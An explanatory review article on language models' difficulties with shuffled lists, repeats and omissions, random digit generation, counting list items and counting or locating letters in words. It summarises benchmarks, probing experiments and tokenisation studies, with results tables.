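Users complained about faulty lists early on. In May 2023, one wanted 53 non-repeating numbers from 1 to 59. Another asked GPT-3.5 to shuffle the hiragana, the basic characters of written Japanese. Although the first request leaves out six numbers, it also depends heavily on keeping track of which numbers have been used, because 53 independent draws from 59 numbers would contain about 18 repeats. Both cases concern old models, and single complaints cannot show how often a model fails.

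The same errors occur when the order is not meant to be random. Some search systems give a model a batch of documents with identifiers and ask it to list all the identifiers from most to least relevant. The answer should be a permutation, but *Likert or Not* (2025), a comparison of ways to have models judge relevance, reports that models sometimes failed to return every identifier. The researchers' software retried a failed request up to three times and put any document still missing in last place. *RankLLM* (2025), a software package for such systems, sorts faulty answers into three types: wrong format, repetition and missing documents. Biased random choices cannot explain these failures, because the task does not ask for a random choice.

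Diffusion models, which fill in many positions at once, can also produce duplicates and omissions when they write a ranking in their usual way, according to *DiffuRank* (2026). The paper instead has the model estimate, in a single pass, the probability of each document at each rank. Software then solves an assignment problem that matches each document to exactly one rank. The result is always a valid permutation, whatever the model's estimates are.

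Rearranging items is also harder than copying them in their original order. *Right Values, Wrong Places* (2026) tested two models on copying 48 records into a nested data structure. Google's Gemma 12B succeeded with only 2 of 24 sets when the records arrived in random order, and with 7 of 24 when they arrived in the order the output required. The failures include misplaced records, so these figures don't measure repeats and omissions, but they are relevant to shuffling because it always requires the model to write items in a different order from the one it was given.

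In *Attention Overflow*, Sileo (2024) gave models a long list and asked for items that were not on it, which amounts to the last step of the shuffle, finding what is missing. In one version the list was a shuffled range of whole numbers with gaps, and in another it was a set of films, to which the model had to recommend additions. Once the list reached around 100 items, the best models of mid-2024 began to suggest items already on it. To avoid this, a model has to take account of every item on the list at once. The result is two years old, so the 100-item threshold should not be applied to current models.

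A more recent experiment shows that a model may overlook omissions even when asked to find them. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), researchers gave models draft answer keys to correct for 240 vocabulary questions, each with several correct answers. Some keys contained two wrong words, and others were missing two correct ones. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B caught 71% of the wrong words but restored only 10% of the missing ones.

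The model also deleted too much. It marked about two words for removal in each correct key, and this over-deletion explains part of its success with wrong words. A model ten times the size restored more of the missing words, but only by adding many unsupported ones. With stronger reviewers and more information, the gap changed in size but stayed in the same direction.

A model can judge an added word because it appears in the text, but to notice a missing word it must know from another source what belongs there. A list of the numbers 1 to 50 is easier to review, because the full set is known and a repeat in a list of 50 means that a number is missing. A repeat in a list of "all the countries that border Germany" doesn't show whether a country is missing.

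### Valid lists in a favourite order

A chatbot can list every item exactly once and still fail to order the items randomly. The clearest evidence comes from *UnpredictaBench*, published in June 2026. It has 448 tasks that each require one random result, and it runs every task 100 times per model in separate calls. Most tasks require a number from a particular distribution, but 20 require a shuffled list, which has about three items on average and at most five.

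The benchmark's main score, KS@100, is the percentage of tasks on which the model's 100 results are compatible with the right distribution. For each task, the researchers draw 10,000 correct results with ordinary software and compare the two sets with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. The test calculates the share of each set that lies at or below each possible value, then finds the largest difference between the two shares. The researchers chose a lenient cut-off. By the usual formula, a model fails a task only if this difference is more than about 22 percentage points. A standard random number generator passes every task.

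Even so, no model scored above 40% in the main comparison. These are some of the results:

| Model | Score on all tasks | Score on shuffling | Shuffling calls that needed a retry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Super 120B | 32.6% | 21.1% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 23.9% | 5.3% | 0.05% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21.7% | 36.8% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 17.7% | 36.8% | 1.55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Mercury 2 | 8.5% | 0% | 2.05% |
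| Llama 3.2 1B | 8.1% | 36.8% | 0.90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.7% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave usable answers to every shuffling task without a retry, but they passed none of the tasks because their choice of answers was far from even. Two very small models did as well as any on uniformity, with slightly more unusable replies. Mercury 2, a diffusion model, had the highest retry rate and also scored zero, so generating text by diffusion did not help. The shuffling scores are coarse because they are all multiples of one nineteenth. The top score of 36.8% probably means that a model passed seven of 19 lists.

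The shuffling score depends only on which item comes first. The researchers turn a list into a single number by counting how many of the later items rank below the first one. A model could therefore pass by choosing the first item fairly and always writing the others in ascending order. With three items, it would produce 1, 2, 3; 2, 1, 3; and 3, 1, 2 equally often, and never the other three orderings. A pass shows only that each item comes first about equally often, but a failure is strong evidence of bias because the test is so lenient. Models with a score of zero failed this test on every list.

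Retry rates are the benchmark's closest measure of validity. The software retried after any reply it could not turn into a valid result, including malformed lists, empty replies and refusals. The rate for shuffling never exceeded 2.05% and, by the researchers' count, was zero for 13 of the 20 models. However, the rates do not distinguish between repeats, omissions and other faults, and a three-item list is a very easy memory test. The models also answered with reasoning mode off, so the results describe only direct answers.

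None of this gives an error rate for longer lists, where mistakes would matter more. If a teacher asks a chatbot to put thirty pupils in random order and cuts the list into six groups, one repeated name puts a pupil in two groups and leaves another out. In a shuffled deck of 52 cards, a second queen of hearts means that another card is missing. Clinical trials often use a different kind of list, in which each block of four patients has two on each treatment, in one of six possible orders. These lists need repeats, but the balance has to be exact. A tester would need to check each task at its real length and count both the invalid lists and those that appear too often.

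### Random digits that avoid repeats

Repeats are expected when every draw is independent. Each digit has a one in ten chance of matching the one before it, so 100 random digits should contain about ten adjacent repeats.

Models asked for random sequences produce too few repeats. Gu and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for one digit from 0 to 9 at a time, including all its earlier answers in each new request. The totals were much more even than in separate calls, where the model favoured certain digits. However, the answers were no longer independent. The correlation between each digit and the ones that followed it should be close to zero, but it was negative for roughly the next ten digits, and the model tended to choose a digit far from the one it had just given.

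One of the printed sequences shows how strong this tendency can be. It starts with 4, 8, 2, 6, 3, 5, 9, 1, 0, 7, which is a permutation of 0 to 9, and the next ten digits are another permutation in a different order. A random sequence would begin with two permutations about once in 7.6 million attempts. The first 60 digits also contain no adjacent repeats, which would happen by chance in about one in 500 sequences.

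This habit of avoiding repeats would suit a request for the ten digits in random order, each exactly once, but it is wrong for independent digits, because an observer who has seen nine different digits can guess the tenth. Written reasoning did not help. In the printed examples, the model correctly wrote that earlier results were irrelevant to the next draw, but still produced a sequence that avoided repeats.

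When the request included only the most recent digit, the results were much worse. Gemini mostly alternated between low numbers (1 and 2) and 7. The fuller history had at least shown which digits Gemini had underused.

The third method was to ask for 1,024 digits in a single reply. In some replies the model fell into a loop. One started irregularly, but after about forty digits it kept repeating the block 4, 9, 0, 3, 7, 1, 8, 2, 6, 5. A random sequence of 1,024 digits should have about 102 adjacent repeats, but this reply had one, a pair of 2s near the beginning. Another reply ended by repeatedly counting from 1 to 9 and then 0.

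A test that only counts how often each digit appears would rate such a loop as excellent, since every digit has a share of almost exactly 10%. Testers therefore have to check the order too. *Reasoning Under Uncertainty* (2025), a study of how models handle probabilities, found a similar problem. The models' samples often followed the order of the examples in the prompt. A reasoning model based on Qwen prioritized correct frequencies over a random order. It worked out how often each of its 84 results should appear and wrote that the list then needed shuffling, but added "since I can't perform the shuffling here".

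### One long reply or a thousand short ones

The earlier numbers in a reply can therefore make the totals fairer. Zhao and colleagues also ran their test of eleven models and fifteen distributions with 1,000 numbers in one reply. The median model passed one distribution, whereas ten of the eleven models passed none when the numbers came from separate calls. GPT-4o did best, passing six, and three models still passed none.

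GPT-4o spread its numbers between 0 and 1 more evenly when it gave them all in a single reply than when it gave each in a separate call. To match an even spread, the numbers from separate calls would have had to move by 0.16 on average, and those from the single reply by only 0.02. For a model that always answered 0.5, the figure would be 0.25. On a 70/30 coin, GPT-4o was 31 percentage points off the target in separate calls and matched it almost exactly in the single reply.

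A model that writes a whole list in one reply can follow too many high numbers with lower ones, which it cannot do when each number comes from a separate call. But a long reply also contains the model's mistakes, and any pattern that appears becomes part of the text the model continues.

Zhao and colleagues describe this as a contest between correction and drift. If E(N) is the error after N numbers, and N₀ is the shortest length they tested, then

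E(N) = E(N₀) − correction + drift

Correction is the largest drop in error below E(N₀) at any length so far, and drift is how far the current error exceeds the lowest so far. The equation is true by definition, so it describes the curve's shape without explaining it. To see that shape, the researchers asked two models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2, for between 50 and 2,000 numbers from a bell curve and from a 70/30 coin. In the single replies, the error fell at first and then rose steadily beyond about 1,000 numbers.

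Gemini's loops fit this account well, since a repeated block is a pattern that continues itself. But the evidence for drift covers only two models and two distributions. The error also rose slightly in separate calls, where no answer can influence the next. Correction and drift within a reply cannot explain that rise, so some of the increase in the long replies may also have another cause.

Shorter lists can capture some of the benefit with less of the risk. *UnpredictaBench* asked four models for 10 or 35 values per reply, instead of one, and combined the replies until they had 100 values. Nemotron 3 Super, the strongest model, passed about 35% of the text and code tasks with one value per reply, 52% with ten and 41% with 35. Olmo 3 7B rose from about 6% to 24% with either length, while Llama 3.2 1B got worse with both.

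A long list can also be balanced overall but start predictably. Gu and colleagues compared the first and second numbers across many batches from Gemini 2.5 Pro and found that the model favoured particular digits in both positions. For a bell curve, it always started within a very narrow range. A person who asks for one random list and uses only the first few entries would get the numbers the model favours, even if the full list had the right totals.

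Newer models have the same weakness when they write random strings. *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that has a model write two strings and compares them to make a random choice. On a scale from 0 to 1, the rate of repeated four-character openings was 0.534 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.206 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For the first eight characters, Claude's rate was still 0.264. Shuffling the characters within each string reduced Claude's two rates to 0.053 and 0.003, but a preference for certain characters remained because shuffling doesn't change how often each character occurs.

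Long lists are also more likely than short ones to break down at higher temperatures. At a temperature of 1.2, Zhao and colleagues got unreadable replies from GPT-4o in all five attempts for three of the fifteen distributions. The chance of an irrelevant token may be small at any one step, but a list of a thousand numbers takes thousands of steps to generate.

Many models do not even write the right quantity of numbers. Zhao and colleagues told models to write exactly the requested quantity, "Not {n_samples}-1, not {n_samples}+1", and warned that a wrong count would make the answer invalid. *UnpredictaBench* stopped at 35 values per reply because models consistently skipped numbers or broke off early in longer lists. When Gu and colleagues asked for 1,024 values, Qwen3 often replaced most of the list with an ellipsis. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote its lists out, but their lengths varied widely between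 attempts, and some ran to more than 10,000 numbers. Gu and colleagues attribute this to models' difficulty with counting.

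## Counting the items in a list

To list exactly fifty numbers, a chatbot needs a running total of how many it has written. In an ordinary list such as "8, 7, 1", no single token records that there are three numbers so far. Unless the chatbot numbers its entries, it has to work out the total again from the whole list at every step.

Counting the items in a list is harder than avoiding repeats in one respect, because the model has to take every entry into account, whereas it only has to find one earlier 7 to rule out a second. Researchers usually test counting by showing a model a finished sequence and asking how many items it contains. To write a list of a set length, the model has to count the items and also stop at the right number.

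### Why averages lose the total

Most chatbots use a network design called the transformer. It represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention updates a token's vector with information from the tokens before it. Attention gives the tokens weights that add up to 1 and takes the weighted average of their vectors.

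An average preserves proportions but not totals, so the average of ten identical vectors is the same as the average of two. *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) gives a general version of this argument. If a sequence is written out twice, as when "a a b" becomes "a a b a a b", every count doubles but the proportions stay the same (two-thirds "a" in this case), and a transformer with no information about position produces exactly the same output.

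Real models do have information about position, which they can use to avoid the problem. Suppose the model has to count how often the last letter occurs in "a a b b a c c d a". The last "a" can give almost all its attention to tokens identical to itself. There are four, including the last one, so each gets a weight of about 1/4. If the model marks the last position, it can read off that token's weight and convert 1/4 into 4.

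The conversion gets harder as the count grows. Going from four items to five lowers the weight by 0.05, but going from 100 to 101 lowers it by only about 0.0001. Yehudai and colleagues proved that the part of the network that does the conversion must grow in proportion to the sequence's length. A model of fixed size therefore can't use this method to count accurately at every length.

Another method gives each entry in the vocabulary its own place in the vector, so that the average shows every token's share of the text. The vector must then have at least as many numbers as the vocabulary has entries. Chatbots have vocabularies of 50,000 entries or more and much shorter vectors, so the tokens' vectors overlap and the average shows the shares less clearly.

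Models also have difficulty counting long runs of the same token. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) proved in *Transformers need glasses!* that, as a run of identical tokens grows, its final vector becomes more and more like that of a run one token longer, assuming that information about position fades with distance. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so at some length the two vectors are stored as the same numbers and the model must give the same answer for both runs. In Google's Gemma 7B, the difference between the vectors was close to the limit of precision at around 50 repeated digits. Varying the digits delayed the problem.

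None of this proves that a chatbot can't count to fifty. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (2025) proves that transformers can in principle express very complicated counting rules, so the question is what they learn in practice. A person counts by adding one for each item, but a transformer passes every sequence through the same number of layers, whatever its length, as *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization* (2024) points out. In the experiments in *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively* (2024), transformers with one or two layers struggled to learn a general way of counting. Four-layer transformers succeeded, but they needed different ways of encoding position for different kinds of counting.

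Training also affects accuracy. Yehudai and colleagues asked four small models to give counts immediately. Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2 got much worse as the sequences grew longer. Qwen 2.5 and Phi 3.5, which had been trained on far more code, mathematics or artificial logic exercises, made much smaller errors, though these also rose with length.

### How far 205 models can count

To measure the limit directly, Dai and Fan sent each model a row of identical letters ("a, a, a" and so on), asked how many times "a" occurred, and told it to reply with a single whole number. They began with one letter and added one at a time, usually asking once at each length. The models could not use tools, and an answer off by one counted as wrong.

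Dai and Fan summarize each model's long record of right and wrong answers as its *counting capacity*, the list length up to which the model gives the exact count more often than not. The first wrong answer is a poor measure of the limit because it is usually an isolated slip. In 284 of 296 measurements, the model counted longer lists correctly after its first error.

To find it, they try every possible cut in the record. Suppose the record has n answers, k of them before the cut, with c₁ correct answers before it and c₂ after it. The share of correct answers is then p₁ = c₁/k before the cut and p₂ = c₂/(n − k) after it. They choose the cut that maximises

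c₁ ln p₁ + (k − c₁) ln(1 − p₁) + c₂ ln p₂ + (n − k − c₂) ln(1 − p₂)

with p₁ above one half and p₂ below it. This formula is the logarithm of the probability of the observed record, given those two rates.

Suppose a model answers correctly for every length up to 40 items except 23, and incorrectly for every length from 41 to 60 except 50. A cut at 40 gives rates of 97.5% and 5%, and the formula gives −8.6. A cut at 22, just before the first error, gives −26.3, a much worse fit. The model's counting capacity is therefore 40. Dai and Fan accept a boundary only if two rates fit the record clearly better than one.

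They tested 205 models, many of them with reasoning mode both on and off. Every model whose limit they could determine lost count eventually. The median capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627. These are some of the results, with the higher figure for models tested in both modes:

| Model | Counting capacity |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 627 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 622 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 518 |
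| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 352 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 317 |
| GPT-5.4 | 208 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 179 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 92 |
| GPT-4o | 50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 27 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2 |

Newer models are not reliably better. Anthropic's Opus models scored near 600 through version 4.6, but the next three releases scored between 109 and 179. The median score rose from 35 for the four models from 2023 to 56 for models released in 2026, while the median amount of text the models could take in grew about eightyfold.

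Repeated tests of the same model usually gave similar results, but a single test could be 20 to 30% off, so small differences in the table mean little. The pattern of errors is distinctive enough to identify a model. When Dai and Fan tested a reseller that offered several Claude models, they measured a capacity of 460 to 480 under every model name they tested and got almost identical answers. The operator later confirmed that all the names led to the same model.

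### Sudden failure and round numbers

Counting accuracy drops suddenly as lists get longer, typically from above 80% to below 20% as the list grows by only a tenth of the counting capacity. Claude Fable 5, for instance, was right at least 80% of the time at 313 items but at most 20% of the time at 345. A user who has seen a chatbot count 300 items correctly therefore has little reason to trust it with 350.

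Many of the wrong answers are round numbers that a model gives for lists of different lengths, which suggests that it is guessing. Barbero and colleagues saw the same pattern in Gemini 1.5, whose most common answer by far was 100.

Other answers are wrong by exactly 100. When Gemini 3.7 Flash went beyond its limit, 32 of its 47 wrong answers were exactly 100 too low. To check whether the model was only miswriting the number, Dai and Fan asked for the count in English words, and 31 of 62 errors were still exactly 100 too low, such as "one hundred ninety-seven" for 297. When they asked for only the last digit, the model was right 233 times out of 240, at lengths of up to 479. It had kept track of the units but lost a whole hundred. Because this model reasons before it answers, the slip may have happened in its reasoning.

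The symbols used in a list also affect how far a model can count, although they don't change the number of items. In one test, Claude Sonnet 5 counted up to 89 letters when commas separated them, but only up to 19 when a section sign (§) did. Claude Sonnet 4.6 dropped from 370 to 42, while Gemini 3.7 Flash barely changed. The number of tokens explains little of this. A model that had learned to count items in general would do equally well with any separator. Still, the models that counted well with some symbols mostly counted well with others. Across 16 models and 11 combinations of symbol and separator, the choice of model accounted for 77% of the variation in capacity (on a logarithmic scale) and the symbols alone for 6%.

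Models make mistakes even when copying a list once it reaches a few hundred items. Dai and Fan told two models to pass a sequence to a tool unchanged, without counting it. Gemini 3.7 Flash copied up to 420 items correctly, but beyond that it left out blocks of 50 to 200. Claude Sonnet 5 copied up to 448 correctly, but beyond that it added extra ones. A chatbot that uses a program to count will therefore get the wrong total if it gives the program a copy with missing or extra items. The chatbot's software can avoid this by giving the program the original text.

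Adding another task to the request can also make counting worse. Claude Sonnet 5 counted to 95 on average when counting was its only task, but only to about 63 when it also had to follow a chain of linked words. Most other added tasks had no clear effect beyond that of the extra text.

### Why reasoning rarely helps

Dai and Fan compared 77 models with reasoning on and off to test whether written reasoning, which lets a model keep a tally, improves counting. The median change in capacity was zero, although the typical model used 224 times as many tokens with reasoning on. Capacity rose by more than half in seven models and fell by more than a third in two.

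Sixteen of the reasoning models had reached their output limit before they answered. Dai and Fan retested them with a limit four times as high, which raised the median change from zero to one item. Ten still had no clear upper limit on how many items they could count, so their true capacities may be higher.

Dai and Fan attribute the result to a lack of landmarks. A model counting a list of towns could write "40 so far, up to Leeds" and carry on from there. In a row of "a"s, a written total of 40 doesn't mark a place to resume, because the 41st "a" looks exactly like the 40th and the 42nd.

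Results on tasks with landmarks support this explanation. Claude Sonnet 5 followed chains of up to 299 links, in which each word pointed to the next, and kept a running total through 320 updates without failing. When models tracked four objects swapping places, reasoning increased the number of swaps they could follow by a median factor of 4.6, but it increased the same models' counting capacity by a factor of only 1.07. These tasks also differ from counting in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show that landmarks are the cause.

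Dai and Fan examined 697 pieces of models' written reasoning that led to wrong answers. In 434, the final number did not follow from the visible work. Many models wrote out the sequence again and counted their own copy. In 96 cases the copy ran past the true end, and in 125 it stopped at a round number. In another 140, the model kept rechecking its count until it ran out of tokens.

Correct answers sometimes had just as little support. One model abandoned its tally at 93 and wrote "I'll settle on 198 as my count", which was right. Its estimate apparently did not come from the written tally.

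### Finding the count inside the model

Dai and Fan looked for such an internal total in six models whose weights are public. They used *linear probes*, simple formulas fitted to a model's internal numbers to test whether those numbers contain a particular piece of information.

Probes could estimate the count at every layer tested. For lists within a model's capacity, the rounded estimate was exactly right 69 to 96% of the time at the model's best layer, which was usually an early one, and less often at the last layer. For longer lists, the estimate from the early layers still rose as items were added, but more slowly, while the estimate from the last layer fell. The early layers therefore still held some information about the list's size, but the later layers no longer turned it into a correct answer.

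A successful probe shows only that the information is present, and the model may not use it. Dai and Fan therefore transplanted internal states from one sequence to another. Suppose a model has read 20 items. Without changing the text, they replace its internal states for the last few items with states from a sequence of 30, then add five more items. A model that counts the text again should answer 25, while one that continues from the transplanted total should answer 35.

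OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b gave exactly the answer predicted from the transplanted total in 10 of 13 test cases. Gemma 4 26B did so in 9 of 20 and gpt-oss-120b in 7 of 18. At least in these models, the internal states of the last eight to twelve items carry a running count, and the model can continue from it. The method would be most useful for lists beyond a model's capacity, but nothing the researchers could read there gave reliable exact counts.

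### Short lists and the last few items

Ordinary lists are easier to count than a row of identical letters, partly because they are often shorter and their entries differ. In *The Position Curse*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) showed models three worked examples, then asked them to count lists of up to 20 different items. The smallest Qwen3.5 model, with 2 billion weights, was right 78% of the time, compared with 96% for the 4-billion version and 100% for the 9-billion version. These results are consistent with a median capacity of 50, because most models can count 20 items even when the items are identical.

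*Repetition, Not Length* (2026) offers evidence from text-to-speech models that repetition itself causes errors. The models had to speak a given number of items. They spoke the right number 94% of the time when there were six or more different items, but when items were repeated, their success rate was 40.5% at six repetitions and 6.8% at 32. These models are not chatbots, but their task is closer to writing a list of a set length than to counting a finished one.

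Repetition does not explain every failure, though. When Dai and Fan mixed other symbols into the row and asked six models to count only one kind, accuracy fell to between 10% and 48%, even at counts the models could manage in a uniform row. Failures do not always begin with attention, either. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) tested five small models on ten repeated words, found no collapse of attention, and could read the correct count from the internal representations of models that answered wrongly. Ten words are too few to show what happens at the lengths where Barbero and colleagues expect runs to become indistinguishable.

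A model that can count the items in a list may still fail to identify an item by its position. Zhang and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for the second-to-last letter of "X, V, Z, Y", and it was wrong 27% of the time. In a piece of code with two branches, it usually failed to identify the second-to-last branch, which was the first.

Counting from the start of a list was much easier than counting from the end. In lists of 20, the largest of the three Qwen3.5 models found the item at a given position from the start 84% of the time, but from the end only 16% of the time. A chatbot asked to replace the third entry from the end may therefore replace the wrong one, even if it can count the entries correctly.

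Zhang and colleagues speculate that models attach a number to each item as they read, so that the last item's number gives the list's length. To find the third item from the end of a list of 20, a model would then need an extra calculation, 20 − 3 + 1 = 18, before it could look up the 18th item.

Reasoning often improves accuracy on this task, unlike on counting identical letters. With reasoning, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's accuracy, averaged over questions from both ends of the list, rose from 63% to 94%, but smaller models gained little or nothing. The models had only 256 tokens for reasoning, so they might do better with more. Extra training on questions about position also raised a Qwen3.5 model's score on a related test of Python lists from 32% to 71%.

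### Counting and longer tasks

Dai and Fan looked for evidence that counting reflects an ability needed for long tasks. They compared counting capacity with estimates from METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete, judged by how long those tasks take people.

Across the 24 models for which the researchers also had a general ability score, the rank correlation was 0.83, where 1 would mean that both measures ranked the models identically. Because better models tend to do better at everything, the researchers also adjusted for general ability, and the correlation was still 0.74. Counting capacity correlated much more weakly with scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge (0.24), and SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming (0.31).

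Dai and Fan urge caution because they found the link by searching through 66 benchmarks, which makes a chance result more likely. The link did remain statistically significant after they corrected for the search. Knowing a model's counting capacity also may not improve predictions of how long a task it can complete. They estimated only a small improvement, and the margin of error included zero.

Individual models can fall far from the trend. Claude Opus 4 could count to 627 and complete tasks of about 100 minutes, while GPT-5.4 could count only to 208 but complete tasks of about 340 minutes. Over four releases of Claude Opus, the length of tasks the models could complete rose from 100 to 719 minutes, while their counting capacity stayed near 600.

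## Counting and locating letters inside words

"How many r's are in strawberry?" became a famous test of chatbots because even the largest models used to answer two instead of three. Each item in a list such as "a, a, a" usually has its own token, but the letters of an ordinary word do not, so a model has to recall the word's spelling to count them.

### What the model receives

How a word is split into tokens depends on the tokeniser. *How many Rs are in the word strawberry?* (2024), a blog post, shows that GPT-4's tokeniser splits "strawberry" into three tokens, numbered 496, 675 and 15717. Fu, Ferrando and colleagues (2024) give a different split for GPT-4o in *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?*.

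| Tokeniser | Tokens | Number of r's in each |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | str, aw, berry | 1, 0, 2 |
| GPT-4o | st, raw, berry | 0, 1, 2 |

Both sets of pieces spell the word.

Small changes in the text around the word also change the tokens. Rabe, Clymo and Dong (2026), in *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling*, ran 16 variants of "strawberry", with different capitals, spaces and punctuation, through GPT-4's tokeniser and got 22 different tokens. An opening bracket, for example, joins the first piece to make "(str". GPT-4o's tokeniser has a single token for the whole word when it follows a space.

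### Recalling and counting

To count the r's in "strawberry", a model has to recall how each token is spelled and then count the r's. If it recalls "berry" with only one r, it will answer two even if it counts correctly. But a model that recalls every letter and miscounts can also answer two, so the wrong answer alone doesn't show which step failed.

A model's written working sometimes shows whether it failed at spelling or at counting. *State Stream Transformer (SST)* (2025), which compares a standard model with a modified design, includes a reply in which the standard model spells a word correctly, one letter at a time, but then miscounts the Rs, reporting that it sees one and concluding that there are two.

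Models can also fail to recall a token's letters when spelling is the whole task. Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, asked four models to spell single tokens of at least five letters, with a few examples in the prompt. Llama 3 8B spelled 94% of the tokens perfectly, but Amber, a model of similar size, spelled only 59%. All four got the first letter right more than 94% of the time and became less accurate further into the token. At its 59% rate, Amber would spell a three-token word correctly about one time in five if the errors were independent.

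### How a model learns spellings it never sees

A model has to infer the spelling of its tokens from the texts it was trained on. Some of those texts spell words out. Others contain variants of a word that the tokeniser splits differently, such as plurals, misspellings and words in capitals. If the tokeniser splits a misspelled "strawberry" into smaller pieces, and the surrounding text shows that it means the same fruit, the model gets a clue about which letters the usual tokens contain.

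This is an inefficient way to learn spelling. Rabe and colleagues found 11 versions of "apple" in GPT-4's vocabulary, with differences such as capitals and leading spaces. A model has to learn the spelling of each one. The problem is worse in languages with many word endings. The forms of the German adjective "hoch" ("high") use 19 different tokens, not counting capitals or compound words.

In *The Strawberry Problem*, Cosma, Ruseti and colleagues (2025) studied how language models learn to work with characters, using 19 artificial tasks that isolate this skill in a controlled setting. The ability to do the tasks appeared suddenly and only late in training. Cosma and colleagues attribute the delay to how little information a token carries about its letters.

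Cosma and colleagues explain the sudden jump with percolation, a theory of how networks connect. If someone adds links between random pairs of dots, the dots form only small clusters for a long time. Past a certain number of links, most of the dots quickly join into one large cluster. Similarly, isolated clues about spelling may be of little use until there are enough of them to connect. The researchers conclude that models learn spelling in much the same way as common-sense knowledge.

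Hiraoka and Inui looked for where models store spellings. They trained probes to identify letters from embeddings, the fixed vectors a model looks up for each token before its first layer. For the three models with large vocabularies, the probes identified the first letter more than 80% of the time but did steadily worse on later ones. Those later letters became readable only in the upper layers, as the model was writing out the spelling. In Llama 3 8B, the improvement came a little before the halfway point of the network.

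Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, report results that seem at first to contradict this. They tested 16 models with words in a sentence unrelated to spelling: "The word 'cat' appears in this sentence." In every model, probes could identify the word's first, last and most frequent letters from its tokens more accurately than simple clues such as word length would allow. About 70% of this advantage was already in the embeddings.

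The findings are compatible, because 70% of a partial signal is far from a full spelling. The tests also used different words. Hiraoka and Inui excluded words made up of several tokens, because a last token such as "s" reveals the final letter, while Acharya and colleagues included them.

Acharya and colleagues also compared this stored information with what appears when the prompt asks about the word. In the later layers, the question added information about the letters, especially in larger models. In Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model, probes read the last letter less well at the point where the answer begins than from the word itself, while in the much larger Phi-4 they read it better at that point.

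A word's length does not seem to be stored with the word. Probes reading the word's tokens did no better than the simple clues, but when the prompt included the question and three examples, probes reading the point where the answer begins did 38 percentage points better. A model may therefore store a word's first letter reliably and still have to work out how many letters the word has.

### Counts and positions in *CharBench*

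If tokenisation causes the errors, they should depend on how the tokeniser splits each word. Uzan and Pinter (2026) tested this in *CharBench*. They took 175,000 strings of 4 to 10 characters from a public text collection, with equal numbers of each length, and turned them into questions that a line of Python can answer. Seven models had to reply with only a number, at temperature 0.

| Task | Example | Average accuracy | GPT-4o |
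|---|---|---|---|
| Count one letter | "s" in "mississippi": 4 | 77% | 89% |
| Count the different letters | "balloon": 5 | 48% | 66% |
| Find a letter's first position, counting from 0 | "e" in "cheese": 2 | 44% | 65% |
| Find a letter's last position, counting from 0 | "n" in "cinnamon": 7 | 32% | 63% |

The strawberry question is therefore the easiest of the four kinds. Its average score may overstate how well the models count, because most letters in a short word occur only once, and a model can often be right by answering "1". Mistral 7B counted letters correctly 72% of the time, ahead of the ten times larger Llama 3.3 70B, but found last positions only 16% of the time. Its accuracy also fell more steeply than any other model's as the true count rose, as one would expect if it often answered "1". *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) found that small Gemma and Qwen models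 often gave this answer, although their early layers held signs of the right count.

Uzan and Pinter then correlated each model's accuracy with properties of the words and tokens. A correlation of −1 would mean that accuracy falls in perfect step as the property increases, and 0 would mean no such relationship. These are the results for GPT-4o, the best of the seven:

| Property | Count one letter | First position | Last position |
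|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | −0.340 | −0.170 | −0.126 |
| Word length | −0.099 | −0.136 | −0.180 |
| Number of tokens in the word | 0.009 | 0.059 | 0.020 |
| Length of the token that holds the letter | not applicable | −0.245 | −0.259 |

The number of tokens in a word had almost no effect on how accurately GPT-4o counted letters. It made more mistakes when the letter occurred more often and, to a lesser extent, when the word was longer. When it had to locate a letter, its accuracy fell most clearly with the length of the token containing that letter. A long token represents more letters with a single number, so the model must have learned exactly where in the token the letter is.

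The result for letter positions is less clear across all seven models. For first positions, accuracy had an average correlation of −0.230 with token length but −0.306 with the correct answer, so letters further into the word were harder to find whatever the token. For last positions, word length mattered slightly more than token length. Even GPT-4o's correlation of −0.259 corresponds to only about 7% of the variation in accuracy.

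### The dispute over tokenisation

Three studies from 2024 had reached conflicting conclusions about tokenisation, partly because they changed different things.

Fu and colleagues compared different words without altering them. They gave eight models 10,000 random words and asked how many times each letter appeared in each word. GPT-4o did best but made a mistake in 17% of the words, and most of the models made one in more than half. This test is stricter than the strawberry question because a single wrong letter count makes the whole word count as wrong.

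How common a word was hardly affected the error rate. Errors rose sharply when a letter occurred more than once, and the models usually undercounted these letters. For letters that occur exactly twice, Fu and colleagues found similar error rates whether both copies were in the same token, like the r's in "berry", or in different tokens. Those rates should have differed if the models' main problem were identifying the letters inside a token. The models also rarely reported letters that a word doesn't contain. Fu and colleagues concluded that the main difficulty is counting, not tokenisation.

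This comparison shows that one way of splitting a word is about as bad as another. But nearly every word in it reaches the model as tokens that hide letters, so it can't show how the same model would do if it received the letters separately. *CharBench* has the same limit.

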